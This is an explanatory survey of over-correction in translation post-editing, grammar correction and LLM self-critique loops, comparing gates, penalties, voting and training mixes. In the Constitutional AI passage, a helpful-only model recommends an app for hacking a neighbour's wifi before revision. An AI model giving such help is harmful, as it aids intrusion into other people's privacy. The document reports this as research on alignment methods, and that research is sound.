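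Even harmless rewording can cause problems for a translation agency, because a professional reviewing the revision has to check every changed word, and a client may have approved the original term. It makes no difference to a reader who only wants the meaning. So whether the neural correctors of 2018 were useless or merely unhelpful on average depends partly on what the user wanted from them.

### Quality estimation before, during and after editing

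One way to restrain a corrector is to estimate which drafts, or which words, need work. Quality estimation does this without a reference translation. A model reads the source and the draft and predicts either a TER for the whole sentence or a label, good or bad, for each word. Chatterjee compares three ways to combine it with a corrector:

1. As an activator, it runs before the corrector, which revises only drafts with a predicted TER above a threshold. This is a gate.
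2. As a guide, it labels each word of the draft, and the corrector tries to keep the good ones.
3. As a selector, it runs after the corrector and chooses between draft and revision, either for the whole sentence or word by word. This is an acceptance rule.

The experiments used phrase-based English–German drafts from the 2016 competition. Chatterjee tested each method with real quality predictions and with perfect ones derived from the human post-edits, which show how much improving quality estimation could help. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how many short word sequences an output shares with the reference, so higher is better. The uncorrected drafts scored 62.11.

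| Use of quality estimation | Corrector alone | With real predictions | With perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activator | 67.65 | 67.19 | 67.56 |
| Guide | 65.25 | 65.50 | 67.03 |
| Selector, whole sentences | 67.65 | 66.49 | 69.50 |
| Selector, word by word | 67.65 | 67.79 | 71.13 |

The guide has a lower starting point because it had to work inside a simpler corrector, while the other methods used the competition winner's finished output.

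The activator lowered the score even with perfect predictions. Its threshold was a TER of 10, so it skipped flawless drafts but also drafts with one or two errors, some of which the corrector would have fixed. With perfect predictions, an activator that skipped only flawless drafts could hardly have lowered the score. With real predictions, choosing between the whole draft sentence and its revision did even worse, losing more than a point, although it accepted a revision only when its predicted TER was more than five points lower than the draft's. With perfect predictions and a one-point margin, which worked best in that case, the method gained almost two points, so the weakness lay mainly in the predictions.

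Word-level labels worked better because a sentence often contains both a good edit and a bad one, and choosing between whole sentences means keeping or discarding both. The word-by-word selector aligns the draft with the revision. Where one word replaces another, it takes the revised word only if the draft's word is labeled "bad" and the revised word "good". This gained 3.48 points over the corrector alone with perfect labels, but only 0.14 with real ones.

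Guiding a neural corrector while it writes is harder because it generates a new sentence instead of editing the old one. Chatterjee uses the corrector's attention weights, which indicate the draft word it is drawing on most at each step. If that word is labelled "good" and isn't yet in the output, the method inserts it. This simple version scored 62.68, well below the unguided corrector's 65.25. It inserted good words before the corrector could write the articles and other small words that belonged before them. The final version first looks a few steps ahead and inserts the word only if the corrector wouldn't soon produce it anyway. With perfect labels, this version scored 67.03, and 72% of the sentences it changed improved, up from 63%.

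Perfect labels are correct only relative to one post-edit. In the sentence about primitive values, the post-editor had kept "handelt es sich um", so those words counted as good. The guided corrector restored them, which made the sentence ungrammatical again but improved its score.

These drafts were also fairly poor, and the corrector alone gained more than five points on them. Withholding corrections could therefore help little and could lose much of that gain. A test on mostly good drafts would have favoured the activator more.

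### Effort tokens, penalties and copying

By 2019 several teams had built correctors that limited their own edits. Chatterjee and colleagues describe three approaches, all tested on the same German drafts as in 2018, which scored 16.84 when left unedited.

Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, put a token in front of each example to indicate how much the corrector should edit. In training, the token marked the draft as needing no, light or heavy editing, based on its true distance from the post-edit. The boundary between light and heavy was a TER of 40, roughly the point at which human editors prefer to start again. The true distance is unknown in use, so the team predicted the token, either with a classifier or by looking up the most similar training example. The main run scored 16.37. It changed 200 sentences, improving 115 and worsening 50.

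The "no editing" token serves the same purpose as the "leave unchanged" instruction for image restoration, and something still has to decide when to use either one. That decision mattered most on the Russian drafts, where the same team's two runs scored 19.34 and 19.48, the worst in the task.

Unbabel, a translation company, discouraged its neural corrector from departing from the draft. Such correctors choose each word by scoring many candidates by probability, and Unbabel subtracted a fixed penalty from the score of any word that appeared in neither the source nor the draft. The team tuned the size of the penalty on separate data. The winner of the 2016 competition had used a similar penalty. Unbabel's best run had the lowest TER that year, 16.06. It changed 366 sentences, improving 187 and making 110 worse.

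A penalty of this kind acts as the cost threshold described for denoisers. Subtracting λ from the logarithm of a word's probability is the same as multiplying the probability by e^(−λ). Suppose the corrector has only two candidates, the draft's word and a replacement with probability q. The replacement wins only if

q / (1 − q) > e^λ

With a penalty of λ = 0, the corrector needs a probability above 50% to make an edit. With λ = 1.1, it needs 75%, which is the right threshold if a needless edit is three times as bad as a missed error. The penalty therefore reflects how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other, but it sets the right threshold only if the corrector's probabilities are accurate.

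The University of Sheffield and Imperial College London added a copying mechanism to their corrector, which let it reproduce words from the draft instead of generating them afresh. The corrector changed few sentences and brought almost no benefit. The main run changed 72 sentences, improving 29 and worsening 35, and scored 16.84, the same as the uncorrected drafts. A second run changed only 41 sentences.

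These results can't be used to rank the three methods, because the teams' correctors differed in many other ways. Unbabel's, for example, started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text. Pohang University of Science and Technology in South Korea came second, at 16.11, and its system description mentions no method like these three. Its corrector changed 207 sentences and made only 41 of them worse, a smaller share than any of the three above. The team did filter the artificial triplets so that their statistics resembled those of the real ones, which addresses the mismatch directly, but no experiment isolated the effect of this filtering.

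The correctors were tested on the same drafts in 2018 and 2019. The average share of changed sentences that got worse fell from 48% to 35%, and the best gain doubled to 0.78 points.

### More data, and more consistent data

Chollampatt and colleagues (2020) also thought the pessimism of 2018 was premature. In *Can Automatic Post-Editing Improve NMT?*, they argued that correctors were limited by the supply of human post-edits, not by the task itself. They assembled SubEdits, a set of 161,000 English–German triplets from subtitles, 12 times as many as the 2018 neural task had offered. Correctors trained on SubEdits did improve strong neural translations, according to *LangMark* (2025), which introduces a larger set.

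That set contains 206,983 triplets from English into seven languages. The drafts came from a neural system that was adapted to one software company's marketing texts and outperformed four commercial translators by a wide margin. The correctors were general-purpose language models from 2024, and every request included 20 similar human-corrected examples and an explicit reminder that the draft might need no changes. GPT-4o, which had the best average score, improved on the drafts in six of the seven languages. As with the older correctors, the gains were largest where the drafts were weakest. Measured by overlap of character sequences with the post-edit, scores rose from 70.2 to 73.9 in Japanese and from 89.6 to 89.8 in Italian, but fell from 89.4 to 89.2 in Portuguese.

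*LangMark* also measured how well each model recognised the segments that a human had chosen to edit. The models with the best translation scores missed many faulty segments but were usually right when they did edit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more of the faulty segments but also edited many good ones, and it scored below the baseline in every language. The scoring somewhat favours caution, since a valid repair that differs from the human's earns little credit. These models are two years old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

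Word-level quality estimation has improved since the thesis experiments, and so have the methods for using it. Deoghare and colleagues require every unbroken run of words that the estimator labels as correct to appear in the output. Their search procedure tracks how many of the required words each candidate sentence already contains, and accepts only candidates that contain them all. The method works with an existing corrector without retraining. The table gives TER for translation from English and compares the method with Unbabel's penalty applied to the same corrector.

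| | German | Hindi | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 19.06 | 47.43 | 22.93 |
| Corrector alone | 18.91 | 21.48 | 19.39 |
| With Unbabel's penalty | 18.38 | 19.41 | 18.16 |
| With required words, real labels | 18.26 | 19.62 | 17.95 |
| With required words, perfect labels | 17.74 | 19.43 | 17.31 |

On the German drafts, the best of the three sets, the corrector alone gained 0.15 points, and adding the required words raised the gain to 0.80. Most of the benefit there came from limiting what the corrector could change. The results only weakly support Deoghare and colleagues' conclusion that telling a corrector what to keep works better than telling it what to avoid. The penalty, which needs no quality estimator, came within about 0.2 points of the required words in German and Marathi and did slightly better in Hindi. Required words also carry a risk, because the corrector has to keep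 any wrong word the estimator approves.

Many languages have no word-level estimator, and the corrector's own confidence is an obvious substitute. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) tested it on English-to-Sinhala translation in *Confident but Wrong*. They took correctors trained on professional post-edits and penalised them for departing from the draft, raising the penalty from zero until the correctors simply copied it. If some of a corrector's edits help on balance, TER should dip below the unedited draft's score at an intermediate penalty and then rise back to it. If none do, TER should only fall towards that score as the penalty grows.

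On literary texts, TER did not dip. The drafts had a TER of 24.98, and a corrector built on Google's small Gemma 3 1B model raised it to 25.85. At a penalty of 2.5, where a replacement in the two-candidate case would need a probability above 92%, TER returned to 24.98. The researchers then relaxed the penalty wherever the corrector seemed confident, which should have let its best edits through, but every version did worse than the uniform penalty. The version that relied most on confidence scored 25.72, so the corrector was often confident about edits that moved the text further from the post-edit, and a threshold on its probabilities can't work properly.

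The corrector had not learned when to edit or what to change. In a sample of 200 literary sentences that all needed editing, it left the draft unchanged 71.5% of the time, and only 4% of its outputs matched the human post-edit.

The results for other kinds of text complicate the organisers' view that draft quality determines whether correction helps. The Sinhala news drafts were far better than the literary ones, with a TER of 7.93, yet automatic edits improved them on balance. Automatic edits also helped on Wikipedia articles, at 14.89, and on deliberately poor drafts, at 59.19. Wijesiri and colleagues attribute the literary failure to the translators' post-edits. A language model classified 49.5% of those as purely stylistic, and three native speakers checked a sample of its judgements. The news post-edits mostly fixed punctuation and spelling. A corrector can learn to repair punctuation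 even when few drafts need it, but it can't learn a consistent rule from translators who polish some sound sentences and leave others alone.

This explanation also fits the 2015 failure, when the drafts were poor and the crowd's post-edits were inconsistent. But it relies on the scores, and if half of the literary post-edits are matters of taste, TER on those texts partly measures agreement with one editor's taste. Some of the edits that look harmful may then be as harmless as the "sind" edit.

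## Grammar correction: how the share of error-free sentences in training sets the editing rate

Grammatical error correction removes errors from a sentence and leaves the rest unchanged. The drafts usually come from people, and most test sets consist of essays by learners of English. Annotators mark and correct the errors, and scoring software compares each of the corrector's edits with theirs. Precision is the share of the corrector's edits that match an annotator's, and recall is the share of annotated errors that the corrector fixed. Recall is the correction rate, counted over errors instead of whole drafts. Precision has no equivalent rate, because it depends on both how often the corrector edits sound text and how much sound text there is.

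### Why the field weights precision above recall

The usual score is F0.5, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The F0.5 score weights precision more heavily than recall, while the older F1 score weights them equally. If a corrector with precision and recall of 0.60 becomes more cautious and moves to a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.40, its F0.5 rises from 0.60 to 0.64, but its F1 falls from 0.60 to 0.52. Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, describe the competition that switched from F1 to F0.5. They argued that people accept a grammar checker only if its proposals are highly accurate, and that missing an error is less bad than proposing a wrong correction. In one of their examples, the annotator made three edits to a sentence that begins "There is no a doubt, tracking system has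 brought many benefits". A corrector that only removes the stray "a" has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third, so it scores 0.71 on F0.5 but 0.50 on F1.

F0.5 also implies a threshold for editing. It equals 1.25 times the number of correct edits, divided by the sum of all edits and a quarter of the annotated errors. One more edit therefore raises the score only if its chance of being correct is above 0.8 times the current score. For a corrector with an F0.5 of 0.60, the threshold is 48%, compared with 30% for an F1 of 0.60. So F0.5 is stricter than F1, but it can still favour an edit that is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

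Unlike the edit rate used for translations, F0.5 also can't show that a corrector has made a text worse overall. Returning every sentence unchanged scores zero, so a single right edit is enough to beat that baseline, however many bad edits come with it.

### Early neural correctors edited too little

*Approaching Neural Grammatical Error Correction as a Low-Resource Machine Translation Task* (Junczys-Dowmunt, Guha and colleagues, 2018) starts with a corrector that rarely edited but was usually right when it did. On the 2014 competition essays, its precision was 70.8% and its recall 9.5%. Most words in its training data were already correct, so copying the input was nearly always the right prediction.

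The researchers tried several ways to make the model edit more. They hid a fifth of the input words during training so that the model relied less on its input, which raised recall to 15.5%. They then added ten copies of NUCLE, a set of student essays that closely resembled the test essays. Only about 6% of the words in NUCLE contained errors, compared with about 15% in the essays used for development, so they removed correct sentences from the copies until the error rate reached 15%. This step is now called error rate adaptation. Recall rose from 17.3% to 20.8%, precision from 69.2% to 70.8%, and F0.5 (on a 100-point scale) from 43.3 to 47.8. The gain in F0.5 is larger than the three-point spread the researchers found between identical models with different random starting values.

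They also made errors on edited words count three times as much in training, without changing the data. Recall rose from 20.2% to 27.1%, precision fell from 73.0% to 65.3%, and F0.5 rose from 48.0 to 51.0. In a separate comparison, a weight of five gave a lower F0.5 than a weight of three. Elkan's result would predict similar effects from reweighting the examples and changing their proportions.

Error rate adaptation fits a corrector to one kind of text, and learner essays contain unusually many errors. For *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (2020), Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues had experts correct 13,574 sentences from randomly chosen websites. About 25% of the sentences contained an error, compared with 76% in the 2014 essays. A corrector trained on learner writing had a precision of 45.0% on the essays but only 20.0% on the websites, meaning that four in five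 of its website edits matched no correction by the annotator.

To isolate the effect of the share of sentences with errors, Flachs and colleagues removed correct sentences from each test set or added more. Precision changed sharply. Recall stayed the same because correct sentences contain no errors to find. Even when the share was equal, precision differed between kinds of text, so error frequency didn't fully explain the differences.

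Correctors also degrade good sentences partly because good writing contains unusual wording. Researchers tested a corrector that simply replaced improbable phrases with more probable ones. It changed "All types of work are callings to individuals" to "All types of work are called to individuals". This raised the sentence's probability under a language model far more than a typical genuine correction would, but it destroyed the meaning.

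Training the corrector further on 4,729 website sentences, after its initial training on learner writing, doubled its precision on websites to 39.9% but reduced its recall from 20.3% to 15.2%. The new sentences differed from the learner sentences in both style and the share that contained errors, so this result doesn't show which difference mattered more.

### GECToR: flawed sentences first, correct ones later

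*GECToR* (Omelianchuk, Atrasevych et al., 2020) describes a corrector that labels words instead of rewriting the sentence. Each word gets one of about 5,000 tags, such as "keep", "delete", "add 'to' after this word" or "make this noun singular". The program applies the tags, then runs again on the result because one correction may depend on another. In three passes, it turns "A ten years old boy go school" into "A ten-year-old boy goes to school."

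Training had three stages:

1. Nine million sentences with artificial errors, all of them flawed.
2. Real learner sentences, again only flawed ones.
3. A smaller, higher-quality set that also included correct sentences. The source collection had about 34,000 sentences, about a third of them correct.

The researchers then made two changes that required no further training. They added a fixed bias to the probability of "keep", similar to Unbabel's penalty on new words in translation. They also added a gate that left a sentence unchanged unless the model's estimated probability that it contained an error reached a minimum. In the version tested here, the bias was 0.35, so if "keep" and one edit were the only options, the edit would need a probability above 0.675. The minimum error probability was 0.66.

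The table gives precision, recall and F0.5 after each step, on the 2014 essays and on the development set of BEA-2019, a later competition.

| | 2014 essays: P / R / F0.5 | BEA-2019 development: P / R / F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial errors | 55.4 / 35.9 / 49.9 | 37.0 / 23.6 / 33.2 |
| Real flawed sentences | 64.4 / 46.3 / 59.7 | 46.4 / 37.9 / 44.4 |
| Flawed and correct sentences | 66.7 / 49.9 / 62.5 | 52.6 / 43.0 / 50.3 |
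| "Keep" bias and minimum probability | 77.5 / 40.2 / 65.3 | 66.0 / 33.8 / 55.5 |

Omelianchuk and colleagues call it crucial to train on real sentences in two stages, first without correct sentences and then with them. Recall rose in the later stage, although correct sentences alone should make a corrector more cautious and lower its recall, so the better quality of the final data probably accounts for part of the gain. The last row is clearer evidence of the effect of caution, because the model stayed the same. Precision rose by 10.8 points on the 2014 essays and recall fell by 9.7. The researchers chose both settings for that row on the BEA-2019 development set, so the 2014 essays are the fairer test.

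### Language models need more correct sentences

Large language models tend to edit too much, unlike the neural correctors of 2018, which edited too little. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (Park, Do and Lee, 2025) cites a precision of 42.5% and a recall of 45.0% for GPT-4, prompted without examples, on the BEA-2019 development set. GPT-4 thus found more errors than the final GECToR but made many more unmatched edits.

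Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, therefore reversed the 2018 recipe. They trained Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on three versions of the same data. One contained only flawed sentences, another was the original mixture, and the third added the corrected version of each flawed sentence as an identity pair. With the third version, the model still learned to change "Alice have a cat" to "Alice has a cat", but it also learned to return "Alice has a cat" unchanged.

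| Flawed share in training | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
| 65–69% | 69.0 | 57.1 | 66.2 |
| about 40% | 71.4 | 53.4 | 66.9 |

This comparison tests the effect of the share of flawed sentences more directly than GECToR's training stages do, although the versions with more correct sentences were also larger. Including the original correct sentences raised precision by eight points and lowered recall by less than two. Adding the identity pairs raised precision by only another 2.4 points and lowered recall by 3.7.

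The researchers also separated the two kinds of sentence in the last part of training. They trained the model first on only flawed sentences, then on only correct ones at a much lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model). This final step taught the model only to leave text alone, so the learning rate controlled how often it made edits. At a rate of 0.0000001, precision was 65.1% and recall was 58.3%. Tripling the rate raised precision to 73.5% and lowered recall to 50.1%, with the best F0.5 of 67.2. At five times the original rate, precision rose to 78.9% but recall fell to 31.8%.

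On the BEA-2019 test set, the best schedule scored 77.4, then a record for a single model, against 74.1 for the version with added identity pairs. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained the same way reached 78.7. On the 2014 essays, however, the schedule scored 69.2, slightly below the 69.4 for the version with added identity pairs. Staruch and colleagues warn that the learning rate needs careful tuning for each new model or dataset.

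### Voting on edits and pruning them

Other methods leave the language model unchanged and filter its edits. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, ask one model for eight corrections of the same sentence. They split each correction into edits and apply only the edits that appear in a chosen minimum number of corrections. Most grammatical errors have few possible repairs, while a phrase can be polished in many ways, so needed edits should recur more often. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, edits that appeared in more corrections were more often right.

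One test sentence contains "when the semester start, students can not get away from the sunshine". A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B changed "start" to "starts", but it also contracted "can not", added "the", switched "travelling" to American spelling and appended irrelevant text. A threshold of two votes out of eight removed the irrelevant text, and a threshold of seven left only the change to "starts". The annotator had also changed "away from" to "over". None of these outputs included that edit, and voting can't add an edit that the model never generates.

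Choosing the best of the eight complete corrections worked much less well than voting, because all eight may contain a needless edit. On the BEA-2019 test set, Llama's F0.5 was 52.1 with this method, compared with 63.1 with voting and 54.0 with a single answer. For translation correctors, choosing word by word also worked better than choosing whole sentences.

Voting helped most on text with few errors. On general websites from the collection by Flachs and colleagues, it raised Llama's F0.5 from 22.9 to 36.9, and the best threshold for all three untuned models was a unanimous eight votes. On a set of English sentences whose annotators also improved fluency, the best thresholds were between one and three. German learner texts needed many corrections, and voting lowered F0.5 there for all three models. Czech texts also needed many corrections, but voting raised scores there, so the number of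 errors doesn't fully predict where voting will help. Voting added little to a model already trained to make minimal edits.

Park and colleagues provoke over-correction and then remove the excess. Their prompt tells GPT-3.5 to "find as many errors as you can" and drops an instruction to preserve the sentence's structure. A much smaller model then takes both the original and GPT-3.5's version and produces the final correction. It trains on two target outputs for each sentence. One is the annotator's full correction, which teaches it to fix errors that GPT-3.5 missed. The other keeps only the GPT-3.5 edits that match the annotator's and restores the original wording everywhere else, which teaches it to undo needless changes. This avoids much of the mismatch between training and use because the small model trains on the same kind of over-corrected text that it will later receive.

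On the BEA-2019 test set, the small model raised precision from 51.9% to 78.0%, while recall fell only from 69.4% to 67.8%. When Park and colleagues instead prompted GPT-4o mini or GPT-4 Turbo to do the pruning, recall rose but precision and F0.5 fell. Both models are old, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

### The cost in missed errors

The table shows precision and recall as counts per 100 errors that the annotators marked, which makes the trade-off easier to see. "Other edits" are edits that matched no annotation.

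| Change | Errors fixed | Other edits |
|---|---|---|
| GECToR's "keep" bias and minimum probability, 2014 essays | 50 → 40 | 25 → 12 |
| Gemma 2, flawed share from 100% to 65–69%, BEA-2019 development | 59 → 57 | 38 → 26 |
| Gemma 2, flawed share from 65–69% to about 40%, BEA-2019 development | 57 → 53 | 26 → 21 |
| Gemma 2, final learning rate from three to five times the lowest, BEA-2019 development | 50 → 32 | 18 → 9 |
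| Voting, Llama 3.1 8B, websites | 62 → 33 | 249 → 54 |
| Voting, Gemma 3 12B, German essays | 54 → 40 | 40 → 29 |
| Pruning GPT-3.5's edits, BEA-2019 test | 69 → 68 | 64 → 19 |
| Pruning GPT-3.5's edits, BEA-2019 development | 55 → 45 | 59 → 27 |

Restoring the original correct sentences to Gemma 2's training data avoided about 12 other edits and lost fewer than two repairs. At the highest learning rate, the same model lost 18 repairs and avoided only about 10 other edits. Voting on the German essays also lost more repairs than the other edits it avoided, 14 against 11. Voting also requires eight model outputs for every sentence. Pruning lost almost no repairs on the BEA-2019 test set, but it lost nearly ten on the development set and six on the 2014 essays.

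On websites, voting eliminated almost half of Llama's repairs. Voting may still be worthwhile, because without it Llama made about four unmatched edits for every error it fixed. A writer who reviews each suggestion might prefer to see more of them, but no one rejects the bad ones when a program applies edits automatically.

### How many penalised edits are real mistakes

Some of the "other edits" are good corrections that the annotators didn't choose. *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that even short sentences have more than a thousand valid corrections on average, while most test sets include one or two. If many penalised edits are improvements, the methods above partly teach models not to make useful corrections.

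An early manual inspection seemed to support this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?*, checked GPT-3.5's corrections of 500 sentences from the 2014 essays. People accepted 92.4% of them when the prompt contained no examples and 94.6% when it contained a few. But a correction only had to be grammatical and keep the meaning to pass, so a needless rewrite of a good sentence would pass too. The result shows that GPT-3.5 seldom did serious damage, but it doesn't show that the edits were needed.

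The annotations also contain mistakes. Staruch and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to restore normal spacing in the annotators' corrected sentences, and it changed more than the spacing in 6.5% of the BEA-2019 development set. A manual check found that 81% of those changes fixed errors the annotators had missed. At least 5% of the reference corrections were therefore faulty, and a corrector that fixed those errors would have lost points. The training sets had similar problems, so some of their supposedly correct sentences probably contain errors. Training on those sentences would teach a model to overlook such errors.

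Edit matching can seriously undervalue fluent rewrites that people like. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring methods with people's rankings of 12 correctors. ERRANT, the standard edit-matching tool, had a weak positive correlation with those rankings, at 0.39. When the comparison included two further sets of corrections, written for fluency, the correlation fell to −0.58. Two unusual entries can dominate a correlation over 14, and a measure based only on rank order fell less, from 0.36 to −0.13. People's preference for a rewrite doesn't show that the original needed changing, since a reader may prefer a polished sentence that the original writer would reject.

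The most direct evidence comes from Zhan and colleagues, who had experts judge individual edits. An edit was valid only if it was grammatical, preserved or clarified the meaning and made the sentence more fluent. Their dataset lists 1,459 of 2,797 edits (52%) as valid, but 835 of those came from existing reference corrections and were not judged again. Experts accepted 624 (32%) of the remaining 1,962 edits. Those 1,962 included both correctors' edits that had matched no reference and revisions that people had made to essays, so the 32% is only a rough estimate for correctors.

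If 32% of Llama's unmatched edits to websites were valid, it would still have made about 170 bad edits and 141 good ones for every 100 annotated errors. After voting, there would be about 37 bad edits and 50 good ones. The true share could be quite different, because the experts judged other kinds of text. But on this estimate, incomplete annotations explain only part of the low precision, and voting removes many edits that really were bad.

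Zhan and colleagues also built a score that applies separate penalties to edits that change correct text and edits that fail to fix faulty text. Ordinary precision counts both as the same mistake. Before applying the penalties, the score uses a small classifier to exempt unmatched edits that it labels valid, and about 85% of the exempted edits are valid.

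## Critique-and-revise loops from 2023: early gains and the finding that revision spoils right answers

In a critique-and-revise loop, a general-purpose language model acts as a corrector without being trained to correct. It may over-correct because the prompt's instruction to find faults suggests that the draft is flawed. A shortage of good drafts in training can't explain the over-correction, because such models learned from huge collections of ordinary text.

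### The loop step by step

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, describe a loop that uses one model and three prompts:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A second prompt shows the model the task and the draft and asks for feedback. Worked examples in the prompt show feedback that points to a specific phrase and proposes a concrete change.
3. If the feedback meets a stopping condition, such as a high enough score, the loop returns the current version.
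4. Otherwise, a third prompt shows the model all the earlier versions and feedback and asks for a new version. The loop then goes back to step 2, for up to four rounds.

In one example, the model wrote a program that summed the numbers from 1 to N by adding them one at a time. It then criticized the program as slow, suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, and rewrote the program to use it.

The model that wrote the draft also decides when to stop revising. The basic loop returns the latest version even if an earlier one was better. Madaan and colleagues noticed that quality could fall between rounds on tasks with several criteria, such as inventing acronyms, so for those tasks they had the model score each version and used the scores to choose one.

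### Constitutional AI: revisions as training data

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had already used critique and revision for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts written to provoke harmful replies. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. They then asked it to "identify specific ways" in which its reply was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it answered that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When asked to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it advised against hacking.

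The researchers repeated the critique-and-revise loop four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 written principles at random each time. They then trained a new model on the revisions, so its users don't have to wait for the loop to run.

The critique prompt was written on the assumption that the draft was harmful, and most drafts were. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. An inaccurate corrector has few chances to degrade good drafts when most drafts are bad. Bai and colleagues added the helpful model's replies to ordinary requests to the training data without revising them, so the type of request determined whether a reply was revised.

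On provocative prompts, a model trained on human preferences scored each successive revision higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness. The revisions are meant to be less helpful to a would-be hacker, but the same loss of helpfulness would be damage if the loop revised a good answer to a harmless question.

### Large gains on preference, almost none on arithmetic

*Self-Refine* reported improvements on seven tasks. The table gives five of its results for GPT-4, then the strongest model tested.

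| Task | Measure | Draft | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Text using 20 to 30 given concepts | concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making programs faster | programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School arithmetic | problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The two dialogue figures are evidently shares of a head-to-head vote between draft and revision, since they add up to 100, as they do for the other two models tested. A revision no better than its draft would win half the votes, so the revision's share should be compared with 50, not 25.4. Judges preferred the revision about three times as often as the draft, which is a substantial result but doesn't mean that quality nearly tripled.

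Some of the other gains came from instructions that the model should have received at the start. In the concepts task, the first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use every concept, while the feedback prompt asked it to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-3.5 and the original prompts, the loop raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, the first drafts reached 81.8%, and the loop lowered coverage to 75.1%. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* calls such comparisons unfair and argues that tests of self-correction should start from the best first answer the model can give.

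On arithmetic, the loop did little because the model rarely found fault with its work. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of problems, although it had solved only 74.8% of them. For every 100 problems, it therefore approved at least 19 of about 25 wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues found that gains rose to more than five points when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong.

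### From 191 right answers to 183

Huang and colleagues tested loops on arithmetic and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The models answered, reviewed their answers and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
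| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies had reported gains from similar loops. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to loops that used the correct answers to decide when to stop, and so revised only wrong drafts. With this guidance, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. This method can't be used when the correct answer is unknown.

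The published totals do not show how many right answers GPT-4 spoiled, but Reitich shows that they set limits. GPT-4 answered 200 GSM8K problems and got 191 right at first and 183 after one round. If it repaired F wrong answers and spoiled S right ones, then

191 − S + F = 183, so S = F + 8

Only nine of GPT-4's answers were wrong at first, and it could have fixed anywhere from none to all of them. It spoiled between 8 right answers (4.2%), if it fixed none of the errors, and 17 (8.9%), if it fixed all nine.

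The guided loop never revised a right answer, so S was zero and the rise from 191 to 195 came from exactly four repairs. If the unguided round also made four repairs, it spoiled 12 right answers, a damage rate of 6.3%. With a correction rate of four in nine, the break-even accuracy would be about 88%, well below GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5%. This estimate is rough because the guided loop could run for two rounds.

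By the same calculation, GPT-3.5 did much worse on CommonsenseQA, where it must have spoiled between 50% and 82% of its right answers in the first round. With guidance, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but this is weak evidence that it can repair answers. Each question has five options, and the loop allowed two more attempts at a wrong answer. Picking untried options at random would fix half the errors and give 87.9%. Lucky guesses are much less likely on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, so GPT-4's four repairs are better evidence.

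One round of the critique-and-revise loop takes three model calls, so comparing it with a single unrevised answer is also lenient. In a separate GSM8K experiment, Huang and colleagues had an earlier version of GPT-3.5 answer each question three times, without any critique, and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%.

### Why models abandon right answers

Wording affected the size of the loss, but GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 lost accuracy under every prompt Huang and colleagues tested, including three milder ones that did not presume a fault. One told the model to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", another asked it to find problems only if the answer was wrong, and the mildest asked it to verify the answer and explain. With the mildest prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one problem.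 Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.0% in the first round, compared with 43.5% under the "either correct or incorrect" prompt, and then to 41.5% in the second. On CommonsenseQA, the mildest prompt gave Llama 2 its worst first-round result, 24.0%.

Random variation between answers doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy either. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ran at a temperature of 1, so asking the same question twice could produce different answers by chance. Llama 2 ran at a temperature of 0, which removes most of this randomness, and it still lost more accuracy on GSM8K than either GPT model.

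Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, studied self-correction failures in ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models. Self-correction made the models waver in both their intermediate and final answers. On simple factual questions, they also showed prompt bias, in which the wording of the request for revision influences the answer. On more complex tasks, they made errors that resembled human cognitive biases. Two simple remedies helped, repeating the original question and fine-tuning on a few examples, which suggests that the models often had the knowledge to keep the right answer.

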